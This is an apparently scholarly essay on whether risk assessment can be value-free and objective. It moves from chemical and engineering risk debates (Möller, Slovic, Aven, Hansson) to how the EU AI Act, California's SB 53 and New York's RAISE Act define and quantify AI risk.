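Deliberation can correct factual errors as well as bring in values. After the Chernobyl accident, British scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria that their lambs would be contaminated for only a few weeks. They assumed that the soil would trap radioactive caesium, as the clay soils of southern England do. Cumbria's acidic soils did not trap it, so it kept getting into the grass and the sheep. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which the farmers thought preposterous because the fields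 had no fences. Talking to the farmers earlier would at least have exposed the mistake about the fences.

### Deaths in this group, under this model

A defender of separation can welcome discussion of these value choices and still say that, once they are made, the rest is a matter of fact. An assessor might claim that a chemical will cause a certain number of expected deaths per year in group G under model M. Values may have influenced the choice of G, M and deaths as the measure of harm, but the claim doesn't imply that these were good choices. Similarly, a returning officer can count votes correctly under an electoral system she considers unfair.

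We can call this an indexed claim, because it is labeled with the choices behind it. These labels can remove apparent contradictions. The three nitrosamine estimates can't all be the true dose that gives cancer to one rat in a million, but each can be a correct statement of what its model implies.

Suppose that a city of 500,000 people has to choose between two ways of disinfecting its drinking water, both equally good at killing germs. Before any calculation, the elected council decides to count cancer deaths among the city's residents over a lifetime. It also tells the assessors to assume that risk rises in proportion to dose. The assessors then go through the four steps:

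1. They find that each treatment produces a by-product that causes cancer in rats.
2. Using the council's model, they estimate that each unit of dose adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer for treatment A's by-product and a 2 in 1,000 risk for treatment B's.
3. They measure the by-products in the water. A's reaches everyone, at a lifetime dose of 0.02 units. B's breaks down quickly in the pipes, so it reaches only the 1,000 people nearest the waterworks, at a dose of 3 units.
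4. They multiply dose by risk per unit to get the individual risk, and multiply that by the number of people exposed.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Individual risk of those exposed | 2 in 100,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 6 |

The assessors report 10 expected deaths for A and 6 for B, and the council decides what to do. An assessor who thinks the council should have counted non-fatal cancers can still calculate the expected deaths correctly. If the council later decides to count those cancers, it will need a new calculation, but the old one will still be correct.

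This is a good argument, though it works better for the choice of group and type of harm than for the choice of model. The council can decide whose deaths to count, because that is partly a question about its own responsibilities, but it can't decide that risk is proportional to dose. If A's by-product is harmless below 0.1 units, A will kill nobody. It will still be true that the council's model predicts ten deaths, but residents want to know how many of them will die, not what follows from an assumption their council chose. Averaging several models would not remove the assessors' own judgement, because they would face inductive risk in deciding how probable each model was.

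The council also can't anticipate every choice. The assessors may discover halfway through that B's by-product causes tumours only in rats whose livers it has already damaged. They must then decide whether this matters at lower doses or ask the council to decide. The claim will remain descriptive if they add each new assumption to the label, but the label could grow to dozens of entries, and few councillors would know what difference each one made.

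### Risk as a thick concept

The philosopher Niklas Möller argues that no purely descriptive claim captures what people mean by "risk". His *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) classifies risk and safety as thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling someone cruel, for example, describes how they treat others and also condemns it.

Some philosophers have thought that we can split a thick concept into a description and a separate evaluation. Body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, splits this way. Doctors usually consider an index above 25 unhealthy, but someone who disagrees can calculate it just as well. If risk were like body mass index, assessors could calculate it without making value judgments and leave others to judge whether it was too high. Möller thinks risk is more like cruelty, because we have to make evaluations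 just to find out which of two activities is riskier.

He agrees that analysts may define a technical term however they like. But when people ask which option is safer, they are using the word in its ordinary sense, and an analyst who answers in a different sense hasn't answered their question. Part of that ordinary sense is severity, which analysts can't compare across different harms without a value judgement. Möller also identifies three other aspects of risk that he thinks no natural measure can capture, where "natural" means using only the descriptive terms of science. His examples of them are as follows:

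- **Uncertainty.** You are walking alone in a jungle and come to an old wooden bridge. Local villagers have told you that the probability of such a bridge collapsing is less than 1 in 10,000. On another walk, a team of scientists inspects the bridge carefully and puts the probability at 1 in 5,000. Möller thinks you could reasonably consider the second crossing safer, because its estimate is much more reliable.
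- **Distribution.** A new kind of nuclear power station protects the public completely and reduces the total expected harm, but its maintenance staff face a far higher risk than any staff do today. Similarly, cables along a road can save many people in cars while making crashes much more dangerous for motorcyclists. Möller doubts that lower expected harm is enough to make either of these safer.
- **Borders.** Cars appear more dangerous than planes on a particular route, but many of the crashes that involve only one car are suicides. Möller thinks these deaths should not count against the safety of driving, although physically they may be just like accidental deaths.

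It is enough for his argument that we can't say which option is riskier in these cases without an evaluation. He doesn't need to show that the option with less expected harm is riskier in any of them.

### How hard are the hard cases?

We can explain the bridge case without adding anything to probability. The villagers may be wrong, so we shouldn't adopt their figure as it stands. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that they know nothing about the bridge, and that a bridge nobody knows anything about has a 1 in 20 chance of collapsing. Even if their figure is right the rest of the time, the overall probability is about 6 in 10,000, three times the scientists' estimate. The second crossing is then safer simply because the bridge is less likely to collapse.

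This reply works if you can put a number on your doubts about the villagers. Decision theorists disagree about whether a reasonable person can always do this. Some represent such doubts with a range of probabilities, and others give each possible probability its own degree of reliability. Möller points out that no measure of uncertainty is generally accepted, so someone has to judge which measure suits the question.

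Distribution is more difficult for Möller. A critic can say that the new power station is less risky but unfair to its staff. Möller himself likewise thinks that whether people choose a danger affects whether it is acceptable, but not how large it is, so he would need to explain why distribution is different. When he discussed the road cables, Norway had banned them while Sweden was installing more, but officials in both countries could have agreed about how dangerous the cables were and disagreed only about whether to accept the danger. Möller concedes that intuitions about such cases may vary.

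An analyst can state on the label which deaths a figure leaves out, such as suicides from a count of accidental deaths per billion kilometres, but we need to know why we are comparing road safety to decide well which deaths to count. Doubtful cases include a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel, a street racer and a passenger whom a hijacker kills. A parent who is teaching a teenager to drive might leave out the street racers, but a town planner might include them.

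### Which treatment is riskier?

Risk claims indexed to a model can be descriptive even if "risk" is a thick concept, because the two points apply to different sentences. "The council's model predicts 10 deaths from A and 6 from B" is descriptive. Officials, journalists and residents usually say "A is riskier than B", without naming a model or measure, and someone who hears that will take it as a reason to choose B.

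That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures alone. A resident near the waterworks could accept every number in the table and still say that B is riskier, because each person exposed to it faces a much higher risk. Other residents might agree with her if the assessors had also studied A's by-product for decades and B's in only one experiment.

The council could respond by including fairness in the index. Suppose it counts a death twice if the person's individual risk was above 1 in 1,000. B's score rises from 6 to 12, while A's remains 10, so A now has the lower score. Once the council has chosen this weight, the score is as descriptive as the original number of deaths. Someone who thinks the value choices can be separated from the calculation could treat uncertainty the same way, for example by adding a penalty for poor evidence.

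Möller would expect any such formula to fail sooner or later. Doubling might seem right for the people near the waterworks but wrong for well-paid divers who work under an oil rig. The council would need another rule for the divers, and it could only base that rule on its own sense of when a concentrated danger is worse. Such examples make a complete formula unlikely, though they don't prove that one is impossible. A regulator may not need a complete formula anyway, because a crude rule that everyone knows in advance can be more useful than a subtle but unpredictable judgement.

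### Doing without the word

If the trouble comes from using "risk" without saying what it means, perhaps analysts should stop using the word. They could report that B has fewer expected deaths, that A has a lower maximum individual risk and that the evidence on B is weaker. This would improve the assessors' report, because readers would lose no factual information and councillors could no longer say that they had simply chosen the less risky treatment. They would have to say whether they cared more about total expected deaths or about the people near the waterworks.

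Dropping the word "risk" from the decision itself would be harder. Officials need to decide whether they have met a legal standard such as the "ample margin of safety" for benzene. If they stopped saying "safe" or "risky", they would probably say "dangerous" or "harmful" instead, which raise the same difficulties.

The word "risk" also helps people notice what a list of figures has left out. A motorcyclist who reads that cables reduce deaths can object that they make the road riskier for her. An engineer might reply that he reported only total deaths and never used the word "risk". His figure would still be correct, but her objection would give him a good reason to calculate a separate one for motorcyclists. Analysts who reported only the measures they had agreed on beforehand might never look for that figure.

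### What separation is good for

Even an incomplete separation can show people what they disagree about. If two councillors accept the table but prefer different treatments, another rat study may not help, and they can argue directly about whether to protect the most exposed people or minimize total deaths. If they disagree about the dose near the waterworks, they can have it measured.

Separation also makes manipulation easier to detect. When an agency writes down its assumptions, outsiders can repeat the calculation with different ones and see whether the result changes. They can also check whether the agency used the same model for a politically popular chemical as for an unpopular one. This protection is weaker if the agency can revise its assumptions after it sees the result, so it helps to record the original assumptions and the reasons for any change.

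A strict division of labour has drawbacks, however. If the council could speak only before and after the calculation, the assessors would have to decide alone how to treat the rats' liver damage. If residents could comment only on the final report, they might learn too late that nobody had measured the water near the waterworks. Officials can avoid both problems by revisiting the earlier choices during the assessment and recording which parts are measurements, which are assumptions and who chose them.

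Möller reached a similar practical conclusion in a later research project. The project's *Final Report Summary*, published on the EU research database CORDIS, describes risk as a thick concept and recommends "more deliberate methods" of risk analysis. A defender of indexed claims could support the same reform, because the council has to discuss what to count before the assessors can put it on a label.

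## If risk is value-laden, can an estimate still be objective?

Several philosophers and social scientists accept that we can't rank dangers without value judgements, but deny that this makes a risk estimate only an opinion. They disagree about which part of risk is objective.

### Real danger, constructed risk

Slovic comes closest to accepting the conclusion. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, he argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". Kunreuther and Slovic argue that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with dangers and uncertainties, so there is no "real risk" out in the world to measure. The best argument for this view is that every step of an estimate, from the list of harms to the dose-response model, depends on judgement. Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because a different definition can favour a different option.

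The sociologist Ulrich Beck went further. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), the risk scientist Terje Aven quotes him as writing that risks and perceptions of risk are "one and the same", and replies that this makes no sense. If Beck were right, nobody could be mistaken about a risk. Villagers who had never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, would face no risk from it until somebody warned them.

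Slovic can avoid this result by saying that the villagers were in real danger all along. But then an objectivist will ask how much danger. If radon was going to kill 30 people in one village and three in another of the same size, the first village was in more danger, and that difference looks very much like what engineers call risk. Slovic can answer that "more" already assumes we are counting deaths. That is true, but it is an objection to treating one measure as the only correct one. It doesn't show that the difference between the villages existed only in people's minds.

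### The eye and the game

Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, think part of the dispute is about what kind of concept risk is. They borrow a distinction from John Rawls, who observed that people can share the concept of justice and still hold rival conceptions of it. Agreeing on a definition doesn't settle such a disagreement, because each side has reasons for preferring its own.

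At one extreme, probabilists think probability is the essential feature of risk. On this view, whether people chose a risk or are used to it may affect how they feel about it, but doesn't help us decide whether something is a risk. At the other extreme, contextualists think risk has no essential feature, just as many games have opponents, time limits or a way of winning, but none of these features belongs to every game. "Risky" might refer to probability when people are discussing insurance, and to a loss of control when they are discussing a chemical plant.

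Thompson and Dean doubt that anyone holds either view in its pure form. They place Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple near the probabilist end. Starr and Whipple held that people disagree about risk only because they believe different things about the probabilities or value the outcomes differently. On their view, someone who worries about lack of control must really be worrying about a probability or an outcome.

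The probabilist can argue that risk depends on probability and not on choice. A rock that may fall on a hiker is a risk to him whether or not he chose the path, but a rock with no chance of falling poses no risk. The contextualist has a good argument from law. If someone knowingly accepted a danger, a court may not need to know how probable the harm was. Courts also accept weaker evidence than scientists do. The philosopher Carl Cranor points out that a plaintiff who sues for damages needs only stronger evidence than the defendant. If it is 70 per cent likely that a solvent caused a worker's illness, she could win even though no journal would treat the link as established.

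These legal examples show that context affects when a probability matters and how sure we need to be of it, but not that a risk can exist without any chance of harm. Thompson and Dean say that no working conception of risk allows for such a risk.

Kunreuther and Slovic adopt the comparison with games and conclude that the people affected should negotiate the rules. But questions can still have factual answers under invented rules. In chess, for example, White either can or cannot force checkmate in two moves from a given position, and even a strong player can get it wrong.

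Thompson and Dean also explain why many analysts see no values in their own work. An employer or regulator tells them which outcome to study, such as deaths from a certain solvent, so someone has made the main value choices before the analysts begin.

### Something of value at stake

Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, bases his account on realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of what we think of it. He defines a risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. A house on a flood plain fits this definition even if nobody has assessed it.

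Although this definition mentions value, an assessor can apply it without valuing what is at stake. An assessor who thinks the house is ugly can still report that its owners would hate to lose it. Risk in Rosa's sense therefore depends on people's attitudes, but not on the assessor's. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025), which seeks a definition of risk precise enough for a formal classification system, compares two ways of capturing this. Risk could be treated as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which depends on what the thing is made of, or as a role, like being a student, which depends on circumstances. The paper argues for a definition that uses the role. A loose boulder has the same tendency to fall whatever is below it, but it could take on the role of a risk when someone builds a house there.

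Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if a risk is a state of the world, we can't call it high or low or compare it with another. They prefer to define risk as the uncertainty and severity of an activity's consequences for something humans value. Aven (2010) gives an example to show why the definition must include severity. The number of people who die on a country's roads hardly changes from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about it. If risk were only uncertainty, we would have to say traffic poses a small risk even where it kills thousands.

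Despite this dispute, Aven and Renn co-wrote a 2011 paper with Rosa that treats risk as real and its measurement as a judgement. Aven similarly says in the podcast that the concept of risk can be objective, but that any statement of a risk's size is a social construction, although scientific procedures reduce the influence of social factors.

Aven calls a claim objective if nobody with normal senses would dispute it, and he thinks nobody would dispute that the future is unknown. But whether something is unknown depends on the person. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the man who reached into the mailbox didn't know there was a snake inside, but whoever put it there did. The bigger limitation is that this kind of objectivity helps little with decisions. If residents ask which of two water treatments is safer, the fact that both put something valuable at stake doesn't help them choose.

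Hansson (2010) argues in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* that risk is neither purely factual nor purely a matter of values. Suppose a chemical plant fits a better relief valve. The expected number of deaths falls even if everyone's values stay the same, so risk depends partly on physical facts. But those facts alone don't determine the risk figure, because it would rise if the regulator began to count burns as well as deaths, even with no change to the plant. Hansson thinks both camps tried to simplify a complicated concept, and that it is more useful to work out which parts of a risk statement are factual, which are evaluative and how they fit together.

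### Does choosing the measure remove the fact?

A common argument against objectivity, that there is no fact about the risk because somebody chose the measure and could have chosen another, is invalid as it stands. A doctor who decides to take a patient's temperature instead of his blood pressure has chosen what to find out, but not whether he has a fever.

The effect of wording that Tversky and Kahneman found in their imaginary disease experiment can make the argument look stronger than it is. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a similar experiment on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of people who read how many patients survived and 44 per cent of those who read how many died, and the wording affected doctors as much as everyone else. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is often no right or wrong frame. But if 68 of every 100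 patients are alive, 32 are dead, however the result is worded. The experiment shows that people's decisions depend on the description, which is a good reason to give them both figures.

Changing the measure is different from changing the wording, because two measures really can rank hazards in opposite orders. They don't always do so, however. Imagine two technologies that make the same product:

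| Measure | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 5 |
| Life-years lost per year | 60 | 150 |
| Deaths per thousand workers per year | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Technology A is lower on every row. A regulator who cares about the number of deaths, one who cares most about young victims and a union that cares about the danger to each worker will all rank B as riskier. Any index that combines the measures with positive weights will too. Each of them has to choose a measure, but none of those choices affects the ranking.

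This ranking is objective in a useful sense, because people with different values can check it and reach the same answer. But it holds only for the measures in the table. If A makes 1 million tonnes a year and B makes 4 million, A causes 2 deaths per million tonnes and B causes 1.25, so B is safer by this fourth measure. Someone who thinks this measure matters has a reason to reject the claim that A is less risky, but not to reject any of the figures. To challenge such a ranking, a critic needs to name a relevant measure that reverses it, not just point out that other measures exist.

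The ranking also depends on the estimates. If B's figures are right but A kills more than two and a half times as many people as the analysts thought, the ranking reverses in all three rows. An error of that size is quite possible, since even the Reactor Safety Study's official margin for deaths was wider. So better data could eliminate A's advantage even if it holds under all of these people's values.

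### Estimates that turn out to be wrong

Evidence can count against a risk estimate, so estimates are not only expressions of attitude. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who sees little sign of health problems among divers on offshore oil projects and puts the probability that a diver will develop them over the next 30 years at 1 per cent. Many divers did go on to have severe health problems.

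How badly this counts against the analyst depends on what the analyst meant by 1 per cent. Suppose 300 of 1,000 divers became ill. If the analyst thought that each diver had a separate 1 per cent risk, we would expect about 10 cases, and 300 would show that the analyst was badly wrong. But the analyst might have thought there was a 1 in 30 chance that the work would harm 30 per cent of divers, and that otherwise it would harm nobody. Each diver's risk would still be 1 per cent, but 300 cases would be an unlucky result that the analyst had allowed for. An analyst who gives a figure of 1 per cent may therefore be confident that diving is fairly safe or have serious doubts about it.

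For this reason Aven wants analysts to report the knowledge behind a probability as well as the probability. In one of his examples, an analyst states that a scenario is unlikely, with a probability below 1 per cent, but that the evidence for this is rather weak, and then sets out the evidence. He also thinks the public can sometimes judge a risk better than experts can, because lay people may consider uncertainty that experts leave out when they look only at probabilities and past data.

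A single outcome rarely refutes a probability estimate, but a long record can. Suppose an engineer estimates that each of 500 components has a 1 per cent chance of failing this year. Five failures would fit her estimates well, whereas 60 would not. This test works even if her values influenced the estimates. If she exaggerates every danger because she thinks it is better to be safe, she will predict far more failures than occur, and anyone who keeps count will notice. For the rarest disasters, the record may never be long enough to reveal the exaggeration.

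### Objectivity as a way of working

Since nobody can test every estimate against a record, some philosophers look for objectivity in how people produce and criticize estimates. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, calls her version scientific proceduralism and places it between naive positivism, on which risk evaluation can be value-free, and cultural relativism, on which any risk can be justified. In her view, all rules for evaluating risk are value-laden, but an evaluation can still be objective if people can test it, criticize it and revise it when the evidence changes. She would rank experts by the accuracy of their past predictions. She would also require free and informed consent from people before others expose them to a risk, and compensation for those harmed.

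Thompson and Dean doubt that she has described her opponents fairly. Starr, her example of a positivist, gave people's preferences a role in deciding which risks are acceptable. Douglas and Wildavsky, her relativists, never denied that some events are more probable than others. If that is right, more people hold a middle position than she suggests, but her proposals don't depend on anyone holding the extreme views.

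Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, accepts that every risk can be described in several ways and that describing it involves value judgements and emotions. She argues that we should still keep objectivity as an ideal, provided we stop equating it with dispassionate, value-free analysis. Her alternative conception of objectivity pays more attention to context and comes from feminist epistemology, which studies how people's place in society affects what they know.

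An imaginary pesticide assessment shows what such an ideal could add. The assessors have measured how much of the chemical reaches the workers who spray it. A woman who washes her husband's overalls points out that she handles the residue every week, and the assessors realize they have left out a group of exposed people. She noticed the gap because of her position in the household, but whether there is pesticide on the overalls is a factual question that a laboratory can answer. The assessment becomes more objective because the assessors listened to someone with a stake in the result.

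The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen's account of objectivity could cover both this case and more familiar safeguards. As Burch and Furman (2019) summarize it, we call research objective when it identifies and manages important epistemic risks, which are ways of going wrong in the search for knowledge. Hiding which slides come from dosed rats and asking people who handle the overalls each guard against a different risk of this kind.

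A careful procedure can still give a false answer. If none of the participants knows that a chemical affects hearing, they may follow every rule and still miss the effect. Someone also has to judge which errors are important enough to guard against, and that depends partly on whom the errors would hurt. An estimate can therefore be procedurally objective and still depend on values. People with different values have a reason to take such an estimate seriously because each of them has had a chance to criticize it.

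### Who should be in charge?

These disagreements matter for regulation. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, soon to become a US Supreme Court justice, argued that American regulation was caught in a vicious circle in which the public misjudged risks, Congress overreacted, and agencies spent huge sums on reducing tiny dangers. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, he proposed a small central group of civil servants, modelled on France's Conseil d'État, to make policy more consistent across hazards. Its members would have experience in Congress, the health and environmental agencies and the government's budget office. The law professor Cass Sunstein has also favoured regulation led by experts.

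The best evidence for Breyer's side is a table that his critics Kunreuther and Slovic printed. It lists what various measures cost per year of life saved, using figures from a 1995 review of 500 such measures. Flu shots cost $500 per year of life, construction safety rules $38,000 and radiation controls $10 million. At those rates, the money that saves one year of life through radiation controls would save about 260 through construction rules or 20,000 through flu shots. These are averages, and flu shots could not keep saving years of life at $500 each once everyone had been vaccinated. But even a much smaller gap would mean that people were dying because the money went to less cost-effective measures.

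Kunreuther and Slovic reply that more technical analysis can't resolve a conflict over values or make people trust an agency they distrust, and that it may make matters worse. Their point is strongest against the idea of consistency, because Breyer's civil servants would have to decide what to treat consistently. If they spent the same amount per year of life on every hazard, they would be treating dangers people chose as just as urgent as dangers a company imposed on them. That is a moral position, and voters could not easily remove the officials who adopted it. A supporter of Breyer could answer that Congress should decide how much weight each kind of hazard gets and leave the civil servants to apply those weights, but Congress was part of the vicious circle he wanted to break.

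Kunreuther and Slovic would instead bring the public into both the assessment and the decision. Their main example is hazardous waste. In the 1980s developers applied to build 81 waste facilities in the United States, but only six were built. Some states tried to overrule local governments, which often led to lawsuits and delays. Kunreuther and Slovic support guidelines that would let residents investigate a proposed facility, negotiate its terms and refuse it. They say these guidelines have helped several projects succeed, but an agreement to build a facility doesn't show that anyone estimated its dangers correctly.

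The most serious objection to participation is that the people with most to lose may not know who they are. Residents near a waste site can come to a meeting and demand another $10 million of protection. The people who would have avoided a fatal case of flu if the money had been spent on vaccines can't come, because nobody knows who they are. A negotiation that is fair to everyone at the meeting can therefore be unfair to people who aren't there. Residents may also be wrong about facts that a vote can't change, such as how much of a chemical reaches the groundwater. Someone has to represent the absent people and check the factual claims, and experts are well placed to do at least the checking.

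Troxell and colleagues (2026) argue that engineering risk assessment is inherently political, in the sense that it helps decide how people will live together and who will bear which dangers, but they think some parts are more political than others. They hold that hazards are real and that probability is a rigorous way to represent uncertainty about the damage hazards may do. In their account, politics enters mainly when people decide which harms an assessment should cover and what to do about them.

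Troxell and colleagues give the example of a chemical storage site. An analyst could treat it as a source of explosions, polluted groundwater, long-term exposure or accidents that spread to neighbouring plants. All four descriptions may be accurate, so the analyst can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Troxell and colleagues want the people affected to help make that choice before the calculation starts, as did the National Research Council's 1996 committee. They also want assessments to cover who bears the harm, how it unfolds over time, whether people consented, and kinds of harm that nobody can yet list. They would keep a privileged role for experts in technically demanding fields and don't propose settling technical questions by referendum.

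They also warn that the word "risk" can favour industry. If a regulator calls the site a danger, the natural response is to act. If the regulator calls it a risk, the owner can ask for a long study and keep the site open until someone proves that the risk is unacceptable. That can happen, but it depends on who bears the burden of proof during the study. A law that kept the site closed until the owner had shown it was safe would reverse the advantage, even if the analysts did the same calculation.

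## What do official definitions of AI risk count?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines risk much as a reactor engineer would, as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. But the Act is meant to prevent harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and a fair trial, as well as to health and safety. Accident records don't show how severe these harms are relative to one another, for example how many unfair trials are as bad as one death.

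The EU AI Act bans systems whose risk it treats as unacceptable, imposes duties on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that choosing a different meaning can change a system's risk category.

### Harm per interaction or per year

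Gasiola and colleagues show that a probability is ambiguous until someone specifies the event. Their example is a 40 per cent chance of rain, which could mean that it rains at some point on 40 per cent of days like today. It could also mean that it will rain for about 40 per cent of today, in which case some rain is almost certain.

Suppose that a chatbot causes harm in one of every 10 million interactions, and that people have a million interactions with it each day. If the harms are independent of one another, this rate gives very different probabilities for different events:

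| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes harm | 1 in 10 million |
| Someone who uses the chatbot ten times a day comes to harm within a year | About 1 in 2,700 |
| The chatbot harms somebody today | About 1 in 10 |
| The chatbot harms somebody this year | Almost certain |

The expected total is about 36 harms a year. A provider could quote the top row and call the danger negligible, a critic could quote the bottom row and call harm inevitable, and both would be correct, as with coal deaths per ton and per miner. Anyone who knows how many people use the chatbot and how often can calculate one row from another, so the choice of event misleads people most when the provider keeps those numbers secret.

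Often nobody knows the underlying rate either. If a company tests the chatbot 1,000 times and finds no harm, it could divide zero by 1,000 and report a probability of zero. A Bayesian statistician who first assumed that all rates were equally likely, then revised that assumption using the test results, would report about 1 in 1,000. A cautious regulator might use the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range, which is about 3 in 1,000. At a million interactions a day, the same test results could imply no harms a day, about 1,000, or as many as about 3,000.

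Few statisticians would defend zero as a final estimate of the rate of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if regulators accepted it, companies would have a reason to collect less data, since a company that runs no tests finds no harm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10 million, a company would need about 30 million tests with no harm.

### How bad is the loss of a right?

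Someone whose personal data leaks may suffer no injury and lose no money, but still fear what others will do with the data. Even for rights that involve physical things, the severity of the harm depends on whose view we take. For example, the market price of a house may not reflect what it means to its owner. In 2021 the European Commission said it could not quantify the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

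Courts sometimes put a price on a rights violation. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. At that price, a system that did the same to a million people would cause €400 million of harm. But the award compensated one person in one case, and we can't use it to compare unlawful transfers with deaths or lost votes.

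Some researchers work around the missing unit with an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that such a scale could draw on court rulings that one right outweighs another. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, instead use annotators' judgements of incidents in a public database of AI controversies. They distrust exact scores, partly because curators of another database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. Based on how each type of harm is concentrated across the severity levels, they identified political and physical harms as the most urgent.

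An ordinal scale still assumes that all harms can be ranked on a single scale, which anyone who refuses to trade rights against benefits would dispute. It also doesn't specify how far apart the ranks are, which matters when an analyst wants to add up incidents. Suppose company P causes one low-severity and one high-severity incident, and company Q causes two of medium severity. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both companies average 2. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, P averages 50.5 and Q averages 10. Both sets of numbers fit the same severity ranking, so the ranking alone can't show which company did more harm. For the same reason, an analyst can't multiply a rank by a probability without first deciding how far apart the ranks are.

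### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues think simply multiplying probability by severity fits the Act badly. The Act forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be equally serious in both cases, so the exception must depend on the purpose. They conclude that the Act weighs expected harm against a system's purpose and against the costs of regulating it.

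They also read the Act as taking a "severity-first" approach, in which officials screen systems by severity and estimate probabilities only for the serious ones. A probability-first approach would do the reverse. The order can matter. For example, a hypothetical regulator might call a system high-risk if its probability of harm times the severity of that harm is at least 10. To save effort, the regulator first screens out either systems with a severity below 100 or systems with a probability below 1 per cent.

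| System | Severity | Probability | Product | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | High-risk | High-risk |
| B | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | High-risk | Screened out |
| C | 25 | 80% | 20 | Screened out | High-risk |

All three systems have the same expected harm, but only A is high-risk under both approaches.

The main evidence for the severity-first reading is the Act's list of banned practices. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, and this ban doesn't depend on any estimate of probability. But a camera that scans every passer-by is certain to intrude on their privacy, so lawmakers may have considered the probability and found it close to one. For systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, the ban does depend on whether significant harm is reasonably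 likely. Gasiola and colleagues treat that question as a second step, after severity.

Screening by severity also brings back the problem of choosing the event. A single social media post may have little effect on a user's mental health. An official who judged severity post by post would screen out the whole platform before considering how many posts people read.

Companies will make many of these choices themselves. The Act lists sensitive areas, such as employment, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk, but a provider can avoid that category by judging that its own system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for a company's choice of whichever interpretation suits it, for example by reporting harm per interaction, gathering little data or using the lower end of an uncertain range. They say the Commission has not yet presented a specific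 method for calculating risk, which leaves room for all three.

This is a prediction based on companies' incentives, not a finding about what any company has done. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would stop a provider from quoting only the per-interaction figure. Someone would still have to decide which estimate determines the category.

### More than 50 people

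Lawmakers in California and New York settled part of the severity question by setting a number in law. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the AI models that take the most computing power to train. It requires the largest of them to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

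New York's RAISE Act has used the same definition since the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold in its own *Preparedness Framework*, which covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

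The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess four "systemic risks" and look for others. It sets no threshold for the number of deaths, and developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

| Document | People killed or badly injured | Money | What the risk must involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident with one of the three kinds of behaviour |
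| Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | A capability that meets OpenAI's criteria |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or another systemic risk that the developer identifies |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Under the two state laws, one incident with 51 deaths would qualify, but forty separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 1,600 in total, would not. An incident with 51 serious injuries would also qualify, but one with 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage would not, because casualties and damage have separate thresholds.

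An earlier draft of SB 53 could have counted the forty incidents together. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft required more than 100 casualties but allowed them to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If one group had used a model to carry out all forty attacks, a court could have treated them as one scheme with 1,600 deaths. The final law is stricter than the draft about a single large incident but more lenient about a series of smaller ones. It still requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a death or injury.

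### What falls outside

Both state laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. A death is no less severe when a government causes it lawfully, so the reason for this exclusion must be something other than the size of the harm, such as the limits of a state's authority. The laws also exclude risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, and they don't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

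Other harms are missing because they don't fit the three kinds of behaviour or don't happen in a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), discusses deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs as risks of frontier models. It says these have already had real-world effects, whereas experts still disagree about loss of control. The law thus concentrates on dangers with less evidence and leaves out several that have already occurred.

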